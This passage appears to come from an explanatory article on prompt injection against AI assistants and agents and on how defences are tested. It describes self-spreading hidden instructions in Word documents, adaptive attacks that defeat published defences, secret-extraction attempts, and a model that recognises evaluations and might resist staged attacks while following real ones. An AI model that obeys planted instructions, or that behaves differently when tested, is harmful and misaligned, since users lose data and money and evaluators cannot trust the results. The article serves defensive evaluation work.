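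Håkon Måløy showed that a manipulated document can also spread the attack. Hidden instructions in a source document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word alter a new document and copy the instructions into it. Anyone who later used that document as a source could pass them on. Copilot's job was to edit the document, so withholding permission to edit would have stopped the work as well as the attack. Willison reports that Microsoft had 144 days to prepare a fix, but that no mitigation yet covers the whole class of attack.

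Source labels could still help if the software shows them to the user. An answer with the note "based on a file from an unknown sender" gives the user a reason to check it. For a financial or medical decision, a user can also ask again in a new conversation without the untrusted material. Neither method helps much when the user wants a summary of the suspicious document, since any correct summary must depend on it.

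### Test against attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a fixed list of old attacks can still fail against attackers who adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including StruQ, spotlighting, DataSentinel and MELON, against such attackers. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of them, against attackers who hadn't adapted.

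An adaptive test should give the attacker everything a determined outsider could learn about the defence, including the text of its prompts and, for an open-weight model, the weights. If the defence includes a detector, the attacker should also be able to see its scores or at least its decisions. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, the attacker never saw the detectors' scores, so the AUROCs could be lower against attacks designed to avoid detection.

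Attackers can also try again. If a model resists 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends it 100 malicious emails has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, so this calculation extrapolates poorly from a single-attempt rate. In a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

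This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half the test scenarios can't be broken at all and each attempt on the other half succeeds 9.4% of the time. The average success rate is again 4.7% for one attempt, but it rises only to 31% after ten attempts and 50% after a hundred. A good report therefore gives the success rate at several numbers of attempts, along with the share of scenarios that anyone broke. Long conversations can also raise the success rate. VentureBeat cites a Promptfoo test of GPT-5.2 in which the jailbreak success rate rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns.

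If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. In one public challenge, people sent about 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. That result is compatible with a success rate of 0.05% per email. At that rate, another 2,000 emails would have a 63% chance of producing at least one leak. Most of the attempts came from volunteers, and a better-prepared attacker might succeed more often.

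### Include harmless controls and separate trials for media

A defence that blocks too much can make an agent useless. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with changing environments, includes helpful instructions in the outside material, such as steps needed to complete the user's task. According to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, it shows that defences that appear effective on fixed benchmarks can block these instructions too. Tests should therefore measure the task completion rate on tasks of this kind as well as on simple ones where the agent can safely ignore every instruction in the outside material.

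The number of harmless control inputs needed depends on the false alarm rate the developer can accept. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent control inputs with no false alarms.

Gupta and Tembey's procedure in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* is a good model for scoring such tests. A language model judged twice, separately, whether each response followed the planted instruction, and a third pass settled disagreements and unclear cases. Quoting, translating or warning about the instruction didn't count as following it. Gupta and Tembey calculated the detector scores before adding these outcomes to the data, so the outcomes couldn't influence how they set up the detectors. The main drawback is that every prompt clearly labelled the task and the external content, whereas real agent sessions often don't.

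A single average over text and images can hide a complete failure on one of them. If 950 of 1,000 test attacks are text and the defence stops all of those but none of the 50 perturbed images, the overall attack success rate is only 5%. The trials should be separate:

| Trial | What the attacker can change | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text | Pages, documents, emails and tool results | The same material with a helpful instruction |
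| Lettering in images | Words in a picture | The same picture with harmless words |
| Tuned images and sound | A file tuned on the deployed model or its closest open-weight relative | The same file with random noise of equal strength |
| Key-value cache | An earlier input or another user's request | The same remaining text with cache reuse switched off |

In tests, media files should go through the same resizing and compression as in normal use, since these steps can destroy a perturbation. The tests should record changed answers as well as tool calls. If they recorded only tool calls, a planted stock recommendation would count as a success for the defence.

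Developers have to repeat all of this when they change the model. thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported a drop in jailbreak resistance while preparing the two models and adjusted them in response. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that recognises a staged injection might resist it and still follow a real one, so tests should look as much like ordinary work as possible.

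### What developers report in 2026

The published injection rates for the strongest closed models are now low:

| Test | Who reported it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 129 browser scenarios | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5: 0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | Anthropic | Opus 5: 2.0%; Mythos 5: 2.6%; Fable 5: 2.8%; Opus 4.8: 5.5% |
| 720 attempts on Claude Code in auto mode | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5: 0% |
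| Gray Swan tracker, 15 attacks | Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Argon: 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.5%; Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64.7%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 94.3% |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, as reported by The Decoder. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The 720 attempts on Claude Code used 72 scenarios, and repeated attempts on the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes. If we count scenarios instead of attempts, the result is compatible with a weakness in about 4% of similar situations.

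Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Anthropic cautions that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some cases. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2 with another card, which thezvi reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, so the figures for Opus 5 no longer describe the company's newest model.

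OpenAI has put more emphasis on how it finds attacks. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to attack other models, so that developers can fix weaknesses before release. OpenAI says its latest models score so well on the common robustness tests that the tests can no longer show improvement. This is a good reason to build a stronger attacker, but it also means that developers can learn little about a new model from a near-perfect score on an old test. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave no figures comparable to Promptfoo's on how resistance declines under repeated attack.

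The results for Google's models come from Gray Swan's own tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan pays for these public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, although it developed some of the tracker's other tests with Nvidia. The figure for Kimi comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The gap between Gemini and the open-weight models is far too large to be a scoring artefact. But the 2.3% for Gemini and the 2.0% for Opus 5 may come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show which model is safer.

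The rates in the table measure how often a model follows hidden or disguised instructions. None of them covers perturbed images, so a buyer can't use them to judge the risk from tuned noise. A system card that addressed that risk would report a separate result for perturbed images or sound, along with the perturbation budget and the model on which the attacker tuned the files. A test on screenshots containing hostile text doesn't measure this risk, because the text is a readable instruction.

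### Whether anyone can fix prompt injection completely

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says prompt injection may never be completely fixed, which seems to conflict with the low rates. He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

Some Anthropic staff are more optimistic. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and a colleague suggested their article on auto mode should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would like this to be true but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts auto mode could protect against a software package whose normal setup instructions lead the agent to install a second, malicious package. Such instructions look just like the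 ones developers follow every day.

Rehberger's attack appeared less than three weeks after Willison raised this objection. It does not directly refute the result of 0 in 720, because the model ran hostile code without obeying a hidden instruction. But the distinction matters little to the person whose computer is compromised, and a defence designed only to recognise injections would miss the attack.

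Both sides can be right about what they measured, because training can make successful attacks rare without creating a boundary that rules them out. The tests of Claude and Gemini also leave out the hardest case, an attacker with access to the weights, because outsiders don't have those models' weights. On open-weight models, where attackers could use the weights to tune their text, SecAlign's near-zero attack success rates rose to as much as 82.5%. A closed model that kept its low rates against attackers with full access to its weights would be much better evidence against David C's view. Until someone publishes such a result, a developer whose agent can make payments or delete files has good reason to rely on limits outside the model.
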